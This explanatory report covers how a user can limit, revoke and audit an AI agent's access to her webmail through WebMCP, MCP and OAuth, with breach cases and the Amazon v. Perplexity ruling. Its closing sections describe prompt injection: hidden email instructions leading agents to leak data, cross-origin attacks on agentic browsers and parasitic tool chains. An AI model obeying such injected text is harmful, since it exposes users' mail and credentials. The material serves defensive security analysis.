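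The W3C TAG remained divided over WebMCP. In its interim comment of 26 October, members saw value in the proposal but worried that it would create descriptions of a site that only agents can read, and that users might not know which tools existed without asking the agent. Some members wanted the version based on HTML forms finished first. The TAG said its concerns should be addressed before WebMCP ships, and planned a separate document on agents in browsers that would cover how users delegate their identity. Mozilla has been more receptive than WebKit. W3C's *25 webmachinelearning minutes* (2026) record that Mozilla had no strong opinion but thought the work should advance. By October, Farolino was working with Mozilla on changes to gain its support.

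### Dividing functions between the page and the server

A site that offers both an MCP server and in-page WebMCP tools has to decide which functions go where. Klepper and Kulikowski (2026), in *When to use WebMCP and MCP*, compare the server to a call center that is always open and in-page tools to an expert in the shop. They recommend putting core logic, data access and background tasks on the server, and using WebMCP for actions that depend on the page the user has open. A developer guide titled *WebMCP* instead suggests offering the same tools in both places, with the same names and schemas, so that a team designs them only once.

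Alice's webmail follows the second approach, which is convenient but lets an agent call the send tool either with a token, which scopes can limit, or through her logged-in browser, where scopes don't apply. If the webmail moved to a divided design, it could keep search and draft on the remote server and offer send only in the page. An agent working overnight with a token could then reach at most two operations, even under the full-mail scope, and sending would have to wait until the webmail was open in a logged-in browser. This limit would only apply to an agent without access to such a browser. If Alice let the overnight agent use a hosted browser logged in to her webmail, it could reach five operations again.

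## Ending an agent's access

Alice may want to end an agent's access while it is still working overnight. On the website, the agent uses her login, so the webmail service can't cancel the agent's access separately from hers. On the remote route, the agent's client has its own OAuth tokens, which Alice can revoke while staying logged in.

### Stopping an agent in a logged-in browser

Closing the webmail tab removes the in-page tools, but the session cookie stays in the browser. If the agent can open a new tab, it can load the webmail again, and the page will register the same tools. The webmail service may have legal grounds to refuse an agent, but it can't cut this agent off by cancelling a credential.

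Alice can restrict the agent in the browser instead. Depending on the software, she might stop the task, withdraw the agent's permission to use the webmail, or remove the extension it runs in. She can then keep reading her mail. This works only if the agent's software applies the restriction, and she can't take back a request that the browser has already sent.

Logging out ends the agent's access, whatever the agent's software does, if the server deletes its record of the session, because the cookie then no longer identifies anyone. But it also logs Alice out, and when she logs in again in the same browser, the agent can use the new session unless she has restricted the agent. Some sites delete only the browser's cookie and keep the server's record, so a copy of the cookie on another computer still works.

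Alice has more control if the agent has its own session. If she logged in separately in a hosted browser, and the webmail lists her active sessions, she can end the agent's session and keep working on her laptop. If the developer instead copied her cookies to the hosted browser, both browsers share one session, and ending it logs out both.

### Removing an OAuth grant

On the remote route, Alice can open her webmail account page, find Example Agent in the list of connected programs and remove it. The authorization server then cancels the grant, so the client can't get new tokens. This doesn't affect her own session or her other programs. Logging out of the webmail normally leaves the grant in place.

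The client can end its own access too. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, also known as RFC 7009, define an address on the authorization server where a client can send a token it no longer needs:

```http
POST /revoke HTTP/1.1
Host: login.mail.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

token=Zt5nQ8...&token_type_hint=refresh_token
&client_id=https://agent.example/oauth/client.json
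```

When a client sends a revocation request, the authorization server checks that the token belongs to that client and then invalidates it. The server returns a 200 status code even if the token was already invalid, because the token is unusable either way. If the server returns a 503, the client must treat the token as still existing and may try again later.

A "Disconnect" button in an agent's program should revoke the refresh token. Revoking only the access token may leave the refresh token working, and the program could then use it to get another access token. RFC 7009 requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. A server that supports both should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant when it revokes a refresh token.

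In RFC 7009, Lodderstedt and colleagues wanted clients to send a revocation request when a user logs out or uninstalls a program, so that no grant remains without the user's knowledge. But if Alice deletes the program and it doesn't send the request, the grant remains, and a copy of the refresh token in a backup may still work. The Model Context Protocol doesn't list RFC 7009 among the standards its authorization rules build on, so the webmail's account page is the safer place to end access.

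Removing the grant makes the agent's next call fail with a 401, and the client may respond by reopening the consent screen in Alice's browser. She can refuse, but if the agent also controls her browser, it might click Allow, so she should restrict its access to the browser too.

If another company runs the MCP server, Alice has two grants to remove. If she removes only the agent's grant for the company's server, the company can still reach her mail. If she removes only the company's grant for her webmail, every agent that reaches her mail through that company loses access to it, but the agent can still call the server's tools that don't need her mail.

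In a workplace, an administrator may have to end an agent's access to many services. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, argues that when an organization retires an agent or suspects it has been compromised, it should delete the agent's identity and pass the deletion on to every connected system, rather than only revoke the agent's current credentials. The report cites experimental work on extending SCIM, a standard for creating and removing user accounts across services, to agents.

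### How long a grant lasts

A client without a refresh token loses access when its access token expires, and has to ask Alice again. Some authorization servers issue a refresh token only if the client requests the `offline_access` scope, which refers to access while the user is away. Under MCP's rules, a client may request this scope if the authorization server's metadata lists it, but must not assume it will get a refresh token. MCP servers should not ask for the scope, because a tool call needs only an access token.

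Refresh token rotation limits the damage if someone copies a refresh token. Each time the client uses its refresh token, the authorization server issues a new one and invalidates the old one. OAuth 2.1 requires either rotation or refresh tokens bound to a key for clients that can't keep a client secret confidential, such as Alice's desktop program. If a thief uses a copied refresh token first, the server detects the reuse when Alice's client later presents the same token. The server can't determine which request came from the thief, so it cancels the active refresh token, and Alice has to approve the client again.

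Rotation doesn't detect the theft if Alice's client never tries to refresh again, for example because she has deleted it. Rotation can also make a grant last indefinitely. If every new refresh token is valid for another 30 days, a client that refreshes once a week never reaches the limit.

Organizations often create applications for temporary use and rarely remove them, so the applications keep their permissions, according to Microsoft's (2026) review of attacks on companies' Salesforce data. Microsoft's security software now identifies applications that have been inactive for long periods, such as 90 days, so that administrators can revoke their access.

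### Why a revoked token can keep working

Removing the grant changes a record at the authorization server, but the agent sends its calls to the mail server. The kind of access token determines whether the mail server detects the removal.

A self-contained token lists the user, scopes and expiry time, and the authorization server signs it. The mail server can check the signature quickly, without contacting another server, but the token doesn't change when Alice removes the grant. Unless the mail server has another way to detect the removal, it accepts the token until the expiry time.

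The other common kind of token is only a reference to a record at the authorization server, so the mail server has to ask what it means. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, also known as RFC 7662, standardizes the question. The mail server sends the token to the authorization server, which replies with its status and, optionally, details such as its scopes, client and expiry time. The mail server can do this with self-contained tokens too. After Alice removes the grant, the reply is short:

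```json
{ "active": false }
```

The authorization server should leave out the reason, so the mail server can't tell from this whether the token was revoked, expired or never existed.

Checking the token with the authorization server on every call adds traffic and delay, so RFC 7662 allows the mail server to reuse an earlier answer until the token expires. Richer warns that a revoked token may still work during this time. If the token has *r* minutes left when Alice revokes it, and the mail server reuses answers for *c* minutes, the token can keep working for at most the smaller of *r* and *c*. Services that handle very sensitive data can set *c* to zero.

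Short-lived access tokens are an alternative to introspection, because the authorization server can refuse to renew them. With five-minute tokens, a revoked client loses access within five minutes, even if the mail server never checks tokens with the authorization server. An agent that makes ten calls a minute would need 12 renewals an hour, compared with 600 introspection requests if the mail server checked the token on every call.

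The authorization server could also notify the mail server when something changes. Lodderstedt and colleagues mentioned this option in 2013, when no standard for it existed. The OpenID Foundation has since developed the Shared Signals Framework, which lets one service send another signed notices of security events. Its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines notices for events such as a session ending or a password changing. If Alice's employer disabled her account, its identity provider could notify the webmail service, which could then reject her tokens and end her sessions. Both services must support the framework and be connected beforehand, and the receiving service's operator still decides how to handle a notice.

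Sessions can have the same delay. Some sites put signed login details in the cookie itself instead of keeping a record on the server. Logging out then removes the cookie from Alice's browser, but a copy stays valid until it expires, unless the site keeps a list of cancelled sessions.

### What still works after Alice changes her mind

Suppose that at minute 0 the webmail service issues a 60-minute access token, a 30-day refresh token and a 14-day session cookie, and that using a credential doesn't extend its life. These lifetimes are assumptions, and services vary widely. Alice decides to stop the agent at minute 10.

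| Agent's route | What Alice does | What still works | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote server | removes the grant, and the server checks every call | nothing | minute 10 |
| Remote server | removes the grant, and the server reuses answers for 5 minutes | access token | minute 15 at the latest |
| Remote server | removes the grant, and the server never checks back | access token | minute 60 |
| Remote server | only logs out of the webmail | both tokens | day 30 |
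| Logged-in page | closes the tab | session cookie | day 14 |
| Logged-in page | blocks the agent in the browser | session cookie, but only for Alice | day 14 |
| Logged-in page | logs out, and the server deletes the session | nothing | minute 10 |
| Logged-in page | logs out, but the server keeps the session | copies of the cookie | day 14 |

In the third row, the refresh token stops working at minute 10, but the agent can use its access token for another 50 minutes, enough to send 50 messages at one a minute. In the fourth row, the client can use the refresh token just before it expires, so its last access token could work for up to an hour beyond day 30.

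At best, access ends equally quickly on both routes, but only the remote route lets Alice end it that quickly without being logged out or relying on the agent's software. The remote route also has the longest delay in the table, which occurs when she withdraws the wrong thing. If the agent uses both routes, she has to stop it on both.

None of these steps undoes what the agent has already done. If it set up forwarding at minute 5, the webmail will keep forwarding Alice's mail after she has removed the grant, logged out and changed her password. She has to find the forwarding setting and turn it off.

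### When someone steals the credential

A stolen access token is limited to its scopes, while a stolen cookie for Alice's webmail gives access to everything that doesn't require fresh authentication. But a company that connects to many customers' accounts may store all their tokens in one place, where one break-in can expose them all.

This happened to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Its product Drift is an AI chatbot that connects to services such as Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. According to The Record, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and used it to download code and add a guest user. The attacker later got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and stole the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

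From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and cloud access keys (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reports that the theft affected up to 700 customers.

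On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Customers' employees did not have to log out, because the tokens belonged to Drift. But the data theft had begun 12 days earlier, and the revocation covered only the Salesforce connection. On 28 August, investigators confirmed that the attacker had also used Drift's email tokens to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes, and Google revoked those tokens. Any passwords and keys in the stolen data had to be replaced separately. SecurityWeek reports that Salesforce's connection with Salesloft was working again on 7 September.

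The delay in this case was mainly in detecting the attack. Microsoft found that such attacks often looked the same as a trusted application's normal activity and didn't set off the usual sign-in alarms. The grants limited some of the damage because the attacker could reach only the Google mailboxes that customers had connected to Drift, not others in the same organization.

A similar theft in June 2026 has fewer confirmed victims. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, describes how attackers used a compromised service account at Klue, a sales intelligence company, to steal customers' tokens for Salesforce, Slack, Google Drive and other services. More than a dozen organizations, including the password manager LastPass, had confirmed that they were affected. The count may be incomplete because Klue was still investigating.

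OAuth tokens can also leak from users' own browsers. The Hacker News' *Malicious Twitch Browser Extension Leaks OAuth Tokens From Nearly 31,000 Users* (2026) reports that an extension for the video service Twitch sent users' tokens to proxy servers controlled by the extension's operator. The extension had far more victims than Drift, but they were individual users rather than companies with thousands of customer records. A new Firefox version of the extension stopped sending tokens, but an update can't invalidate those already sent.

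Session cookies more often leak from individual computers, through malware called an infostealer that copies passwords and cookies from the browser. The HttpOnly cookie setting doesn't protect against malware that can read the browser's files. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) describes collections of stolen data that include session tokens and API keys for AI services. Thieves can reuse them to get past login controls, including multi-factor authentication, because the user has already logged in.

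Cleaning up after an infostealer is harder than after a theft like the one at Drift, where Salesforce could cancel every token issued to one client. A victim of an infostealer has to end sessions at every site where they were logged in, and the thief's activity at each site looks like an ordinary user's. A break-in at the service itself can also expose every user's credentials. In November 2026, an attack on the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis exposed all users' password hashes and live tokens, according to The Hacker News' *Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials, Forces Shutdown of Key Services* (2026). An attacker can use a live token immediately but has to crack a password hash first.

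### Tying a credential to a key

A stolen credential is much less useful if it works only with a private key that the thief doesn't have. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), published in 2023 as RFC 9449, does this for OAuth tokens. The client creates a pair of keys, and the authorization server ties the access token to the public one. With every request, the client sends the token and a short statement signed with the private key:

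```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.mail.example
Authorization: DPoP eyJhbG...
DPoP: eyJ0eX...
```

The signed DPoP statement covers the request's method and address, the time and a hash of the token. A thief who finds the token in a server log can't produce a valid statement for a new request. If the thief can also copy the private key, DPoP doesn't help. In a case like Drift's, the protection would have depended on whether the company kept its keys somewhere the attacker couldn't reach, such as a hardware security module. Even then, an attacker inside the company's systems might have been able to use the keys to sign requests without copying them.

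MCP's core authorization specification prescribes bearer tokens and doesn't list DPoP (RFC 9449) among its standards. An MCP client and server would have to agree separately to use it.

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), which Google began testing in Chrome in 2024, protects session cookies in a similar way. When Alice logs in, her browser creates a key pair and keeps the private key in the computer's security chip if it has one. The site then issues a cookie that lasts only a few minutes. To renew it, the browser has to use the private key to sign a challenge from the site. A copied cookie therefore stops working within minutes instead of after 14 days. Both the browser and the site have to support DBSC, and on sites without it, a copied long-lived cookie can still be reused.

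Neither DPoP nor DBSC stops an agent that Alice has let in herself. The agent's client holds the DPoP key, and an agent in her browser can use the cookies that the browser renews. But with DBSC, cookies that a developer copies from Alice's browser to a hosted browser would soon expire, and the hosted browser couldn't renew them. Alice would have to log in separately in the hosted browser, and she could then end the agent's session without ending her own.

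## Telling the agent's actions from the user's

After Alice ends an agent's access, she may still need to know what it did. Suppose she finds a message to the plumber in her sent folder that she doesn't remember writing, and asks the webmail service who sent it. The service can check its audit log, which records the time and account for each operation. What Alice can learn from the log depends on whether the agent used her logged-in session or an OAuth grant.

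### The log line on each route

If the agent called the in-page send tool, the webmail server might write this line:

```text
time=2026-12-01T09:14:02Z user=alice session=s-204
  action=send to=plumber@example.com
```

Here `s-204` is a reference number for Alice's login. A well-designed service keeps the cookie out of the log, because anyone who read it could use it. If Alice had clicked the Send button, the server would have written the same line with a different time. Many servers also record the network address and the User-Agent header, a short text that identifies the browser. But Alice and her agent use the same browser on the same computer, so those details match too.

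Alex Nahas, an early author of WebMCP, has warned that when an agent makes calls with the user's session, its actions look the same as the user's in the audit trail. If a user says the agent sent a message she never wanted, the service can't tell whether it did or whether she wrote the message herself and now regrets it.

Giving the agent a separate session helps a little. If the agent works in a hosted browser where Alice logged in separately, its requests have a different session ID from hers and come from a data center. The service still records both logins as Alice's, though, so someone has to know which one was for the agent.

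If the agent called the send tool on the remote server, the line could contain more:

```text
time=2026-12-01T09:14:02Z user=alice
  client=https://agent.example/oauth/client.json
  grant=g-5512 scope=mail:send
  tool=send to=plumber@example.com
```

The server gets the client and scope from the access token, or from the authorization server's record of it. If the server logs these details with each message, the service can find every message that the client sent under this grant, even after Alice has removed the grant, and separate those messages from her own. OAuth doesn't require this logging, and a server that logged only `user=alice` couldn't tell the two apart.

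If another company runs the MCP server, the webmail's log shows that company's name. Only the company's own log shows which agent made the call, so Alice depends on the company to keep good records.

### What a client ID leaves out

A client ID identifies a piece of software. Any of these events could have produced the second log line:

- Alice dictated the message and the agent sent it word for word.
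- Alice asked the agent to "sort out Tuesday", and it decided to write to the plumber.
- A sentence in a stranger's email led the agent to write to the plumber.
- A thief copied the access token and sent the message from another computer.

The first three leave identical lines in the server's log. The fourth might show an unfamiliar network address, if the server logs addresses. The client ID doesn't identify the language model, since a developer can switch models without changing the ID.

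To find the cause, an investigator needs the agent's records, including Alice's instruction, the text the agent read before the call, and any confirmation she gave. The agent's developer usually holds these records and could alter or delete them. They also contain Alice's private mail, which is a reason not to keep them for long. The client could send a task number with each call to make the two sets of records easier to match, but a dishonest client could choose a misleading number.

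The webmail's log is still a useful check on the developer. If the agent's history shows a saved draft and the webmail's log shows a sent message, at least one of them is wrong.

### Naming the agent inside the token

One client may run several agents, and an agent may hand part of its work to another. A token that names only Alice and the client doesn't identify which agent is acting. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, published in 2020 as RFC 8693, provides a way to add the agent's name.

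Suppose Example Agent's main assistant passes the plumber's email to a separate reply helper. The helper sends the authorization server two tokens. The first, called the subject token, represents Alice. The second, the actor token, represents the helper. If the server's policy allows the helper to act for Alice, the server issues a new access token with contents like these:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.mail.example",
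  "aud": "https://mcp.mail.example/mcp",
  "sub": "alice",
  "client_id": "https://agent.example/oauth/client.json",
  "scope": "mail:send",
  "act": {
    "sub": "reply-helper",
    "act": { "sub": "main-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` field names the user, and the `act` field, or actor claim, names whoever is acting for her. The inner `act` names the previous actor. RFC 8693 requires servers to base access decisions on the user and the current actor, and to treat previous actors as information only. The webmail can now add `actor=reply-helper` to its log line.

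RFC 8693 calls this arrangement delegation and contrasts it with impersonation. In impersonation, the new token names only Alice, and the server receiving it can't detect the helper. A client can use token exchange for either, so using RFC 8693 doesn't by itself improve the log. South's report for the OpenID Foundation warns that agents commonly act in ways that services can't distinguish from the user's own actions, which leaves nobody clearly accountable. It recommends delegation, with tokens that identify both the user and the agent.

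The authorization server signs a token like this one, so neither the client nor the helper can edit the names. The signature shows that the server accepted a credential for each party, but a name may not identify which program is running or who controls it. If Example Agent's developer issues the credentials for its own helpers, the developer could run ten different programs as `reply-helper`. A thief with the helper's credential could also act under its name. The chain records who passed authority to whom but not why, so the token would contain the same two names if the stranger's email had misled the main assistant.

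In plain token exchange, Alice may never learn that the helper exists. Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, an Internet-Draft (a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF), propose asking her about it. The procedure has three steps:

1. The client adds a `requested_actor` parameter to the approval address, so that the consent screen can name the agent as well as the client.
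2. After Alice approves, the client exchanges the code for a token as usual, but also sends an actor token that proves the agent's identity.
3. The authorization server checks that the two match and issues an access token that names Alice, the client and the agent.

This adds evidence that Alice approved a particular agent, but it still relies on the authorization server to display the name and on the developer to give each agent its own name.

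Another Internet-Draft, *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, covers requests after they enter a company's systems. A single call to the webmail may pass through a spam filter, an address book and a delivery service. Under the draft, these services would receive a short-lived signed token that identifies the agent and the person it is acting for, so each service can log both. An outside agent can't forge that token, but a mistake at the first service would spread to all the others.

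MCP's core authorization rules include none of this. The optional extension for workplaces uses token exchange, but the identity provider's statement doesn't have to name an individual agent.

### Marks added by the page

WebMCP involves no token, so a site that wants to identify agents' calls has to add a mark of its own. The simplest place is the tool's function:

```js
execute: async (message) => {
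  return sendMessage({ ...message, via: "webmcp" });
}
```

The request now contains an extra field, so the server can add `via=webmcp` to the log. If the browser hasn't been tampered with, this is decent evidence that something called the tool. The caller may not have been a language model, because an ordinary script in the page can call tools too.

The absence of a mark is weak evidence that the user made the request. If Alice's agent clicks the Send button instead of calling the tool, its request has no mark. Browsers distinguish real clicks from those that a page's own script generates, but they also count clicks that software sends through the Chrome DevTools Protocol as real.

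For tools made from HTML forms, the WebMCP draft has the browser supply the signal. When a form is submitted, the page receives an event, and the draft adds a property called `agentInvoked` to it. The property is true if the submission came from an agent's tool call. The page can copy it into a hidden field:

```js
form.addEventListener("submit", (event) => {
  form.elements.via.value =
    event.agentInvoked ? "agent" : "page";
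});
```

The browser sets `agentInvoked`, so the site doesn't have to rely on its own wrapper. But the event exists only in the page, and the server receives just the hidden field. Anyone who controls the browser can change or omit that field, so the agent's software could remove the mark, and Alice could add it to a message she wrote herself. The signal also covers few tools so far, since nearly all registrations in Chrome's trial used JavaScript.

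A webmail service could use these marks to count how often people's agents send mail, or to help an honest user find the messages her agent sent. But they would be weak evidence in a dispute where either side had a reason to lie.

### Signed requests

The agent's software can identify itself without the page's help. It could put its name in the User-Agent header, but any program can write any name there. Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group is developing, uses a digital signature instead. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, published in 2024 as RFC 9421.

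The developer creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a standard address on its own domain. The agent's software signs each request with the private key. In simplified form, a signed request to the webmail looks like this:

```http
POST /api/send HTTP/1.1
Host: mail.example
Cookie: session=7f3a91
Signature-Agent: "https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
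  created=1796116442;expires=1796116502;
  keyid="poqkLG...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0Sq...:
```

The webmail server fetches the public key from `agent.example` and checks the signature. The cookie still authorizes the request, but the server can now log `user=alice agent=agent.example`, which is close to what it could log under OAuth.

A valid signature shows that someone with the developer's private key signed a request to this host within the last minute. The signature above covers only the host name and the developer's address, so a thief who copied it could attach it to a different message during that minute. Developers can prevent this by also signing the method, the path, a hash of the message and a value that the server accepts only once.

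Signing with a secret key suits agents that run on a provider's servers, where the provider can protect the key. If a developer puts the same key in every copy of a desktop program, anyone who extracts it can sign as that program. Giving each copy its own key avoids this, but then the developer has to vouch for every key.

Signing is also difficult when Alice and her agent share a browser. If the browser signs every request, it marks Alice's own clicks as the agent's, so it has to work out which requests came from the agent. When the agent calls the send tool, the page's function makes the request, perhaps after waiting for other work to finish, and the browser would have to trace that request back to the call.

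Signing is also voluntary. A site can use signatures to block agents as well as to admit those it trusts, so a developer who expects a site to block its agent has a reason not to sign. Amazon and Perplexity fought over this problem in court, though their dispute concerned the simpler User-Agent header.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer and works much like Chrome. Comet has an optional agent, which the courts called the Assistant. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity said in November 2025 that the Assistant can find and buy a product on Amazon if the user is logged in there. Perplexity also said that Comet stores the user's login details only on the user's device.

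*Tool or Intruder?* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, says that the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The browser then communicates with Amazon, so Amazon's servers receive requests from the customer's computer, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon.

Both before and after Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to send a User-Agent string that would have identified the Assistant and allowed Amazon to block it. Amazon said publicly that applications buying things for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants.

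Amazon sued in November 2025 under two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and California's similar Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). The CFAA covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. A company that sues under the part of the CFAA Amazon used must also show losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

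On 9 March 2026, the district court granted a preliminary injunction, which would have kept the Assistant off Amazon while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the court thought Amazon was likely to win because Amazon had not authorized the access, whether or not its customers had. The injunction was due to take effect on 17 March, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put it on hold during Perplexity's appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

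### Why the appeals court ruled for Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. The district court had focused on whose permission counted, but the three appeals judges decided the case on the earlier question of who had accessed Amazon's computers.

The opinion, by Judge Milan Smith, starts from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision that held that "access" means entering a computer system or part of one. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without authorization, and the judges read "whoever" as a person or an organization. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their conclusion that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The remaining question was whether the user or Perplexity had accessed Amazon. The judges held that the user had, with the Assistant's help, because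 Perplexity only received screenshots and sent back instructions.

Earlier courts had reached different results. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit had held a company liable after its own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a district court had found that a browser extension did not access Facebook's servers when it passively collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user. The Assistant does more than that extension, but the judges thought this case differed from *Power Ventures* because Perplexity did not contact Amazon directly.

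The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the defendant. If using the Assistant counted as unauthorized access, Amazon's customers might be committing a crime by helping Perplexity gain that access. The judges doubted that Congress intended this.

The claim under California law failed for a similar reason. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) notes that the CDAFA defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer, but the judges held that the law still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access.

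The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the judges thought customers would blame the Assistant for this, since they had chosen to use it. The judges considered the evidence of a cybersecurity risk limited.

The ruling assigns legal responsibility for access under these two laws, but it doesn't give Amazon any new way to tell a customer's click from the Assistant's. In effect, the court attributed the access to the account holder, just as the log line in Alice's webmail names only the account holder. That may not always favour the account holder. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users themselves.

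### Limits of the ruling and later steps

The appeal concerned only a preliminary injunction, so the judges assessed Amazon's chances of winning on the evidence so far and did not decide the case. They wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

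The result also depends on how Comet works. Cooley's lawyers think the opinion allows for a different outcome if an AI company has more control over its agent, or if its servers communicate directly with the website.

On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges, according to Yona (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court rejected Amazon's latest request on 10 September and left the ruling in place.

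Amazon returned to the district court on 21 September with an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit with a statement that its own servers contradicted. The accusation could be important because the appeals ruling depends heavily on what Perplexity's servers did and did not do.

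The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said that the agent can't see passwords or payment methods and that the information users share goes into secure storage.

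Amazon's block also shows that a site can sometimes recognize an agent that doesn't announce itself. Sites can look for clues such as unusual timing or a data center's network address. But a site that relies on these clues is guessing what software is in use, so it will miss some agents and block some people.

### What the ruling could mean for remote clients

The ruling concerned an agent running in a browser on the user's own computer. Other arrangements differ in which computer contacts the site and whether the site has issued a credential for the agent's software.

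| How the agent works | Computer that contacts the site | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's browser, like Comet | the user's | the user's session |
| In a hosted browser | the provider's | a session in the user's name |
| Through a desktop client with OAuth | the user's | an access token for the client |
| Through a client on the provider's server with OAuth | the provider's | an access token for the client |

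Hosted browsers seem to be in the weakest legal position. The provider's computers contact the site directly, so Perplexity's main argument would be harder to make, and the site has given the provider no credential of its own. A provider could still argue that the user is the one accessing the site because the user directs the browser, a question the Ninth Circuit did not decide.

A remote MCP client on a provider's server also contacts the site directly, which makes it easier to argue that the provider accessed the site. But the CFAA claim also requires that the access be unauthorized. If Alice's webmail service runs the MCP server, its own authorization server issued the token after checking the client and the requested scopes. The provider could point to the token as evidence that the service, as well as Alice, had agreed to the access. In the district court, Perplexity could show only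 that its users had agreed.

That evidence has limits too. It covers only the scopes in the token, and a service can attach conditions to its API that the token doesn't mention. If the client keeps using an unexpired token after Alice removes the grant, the provider would have a harder time arguing that it still had permission, even if the mail server accepts the calls.

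## What a misled agent can do under each design

A cookie or an access token can show whose account a request is for, but not whether the user wanted the request. Suppose a stranger emails Alice instructions in white text that her agent can read but she can't see, and the agent follows them. The damage depends on which accounts the agent can use and where it can send what it has read.

### From one website to another

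A browser's same-origin policy prevents a page from one origin from reading or changing a page from another. If Alice has her bank open in one tab and a hostile site in another, the hostile site's scripts can't read her balance. But the policy doesn't restrict the agent, which may be able to read one site and then type on the other, just as Alice can.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026 with test pages they had built. In four of the browsers, the agent could both read frames from other origins and type into pages.

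| Agent | Reads frames from other origins | Types when the user asks | Types when the page asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | yes | yes | yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | yes | no |
| Claude for Chrome | yes | yes | no |
| Perplexity Comet | yes | yes, except passwords | no |
| Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no |

The last column is weak evidence of safety because the researchers just told each agent to do what the page instructed and did not try to write a sophisticated injection. Gemini, Claude and Comet refused because of their models' training or instructions, which a better attack might overcome.

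In OpenAI's Atlas browser, the researchers demonstrated data theft in both directions between a page and a frame inside it. In such an attack, the user asks for a summary of the page, and hidden instructions lead the agent to type the summary into a form that sends it to the attacker. An advertisement could steal data this way from the site that displays it. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include an end-to-end prompt injection.

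Roesner and Kohlbrenner think that if an injection succeeds, a hostile page could also use any of the four agents to submit a form on another site. Claude for Chrome, an extension, could run its own JavaScript in frames from other origins. Both it and Atlas could read passwords that the page displayed as dots.

False information can spread between sites without any hidden instructions. Atlas, Gemini and Comet carried chat history from one tab to another. If Alice's agent reads a phishing page with a fake phone number for her bank, it might give her that number weeks later.

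Security companies have attacked several of these products. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes how instructions hidden in one email led to account takeovers on multiple platforms, aided by the agent's JavaScript tool. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that LayerX got several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, to leak credentials.

Alice's webmail is a particularly bad place for an attack to start because many sites email password-reset links. WebMCP tools could also be targets. Huang gives the example of a bank's password-reset tool, which hostile text on another site could lead the agent to call.

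### From one connected server to another

On the remote route, the agent's client can call only the servers that Alice has connected, and each server accepts only tokens issued for it. Suppose she has connected only her webmail, with the read and draft scopes. A hostile email could lead the agent to read her other messages or write a misleading draft, but the agent couldn't send anything or access her bank account.

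This changes if she also connects a note-taking service that lets the agent publish pages. The email could contain instructions to find a password-reset message and publish it as a note. Each server would receive the right token with a sufficient scope. A token's audience limits only where the token works, so the agent can still pass text returned by one tool to any other tool it has. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) calls this a parasitic tool chain, in which the harm comes from combining legitimate tools. A tool that fetches web pages could also leak private data, because the agent can put the data in the address it requests.

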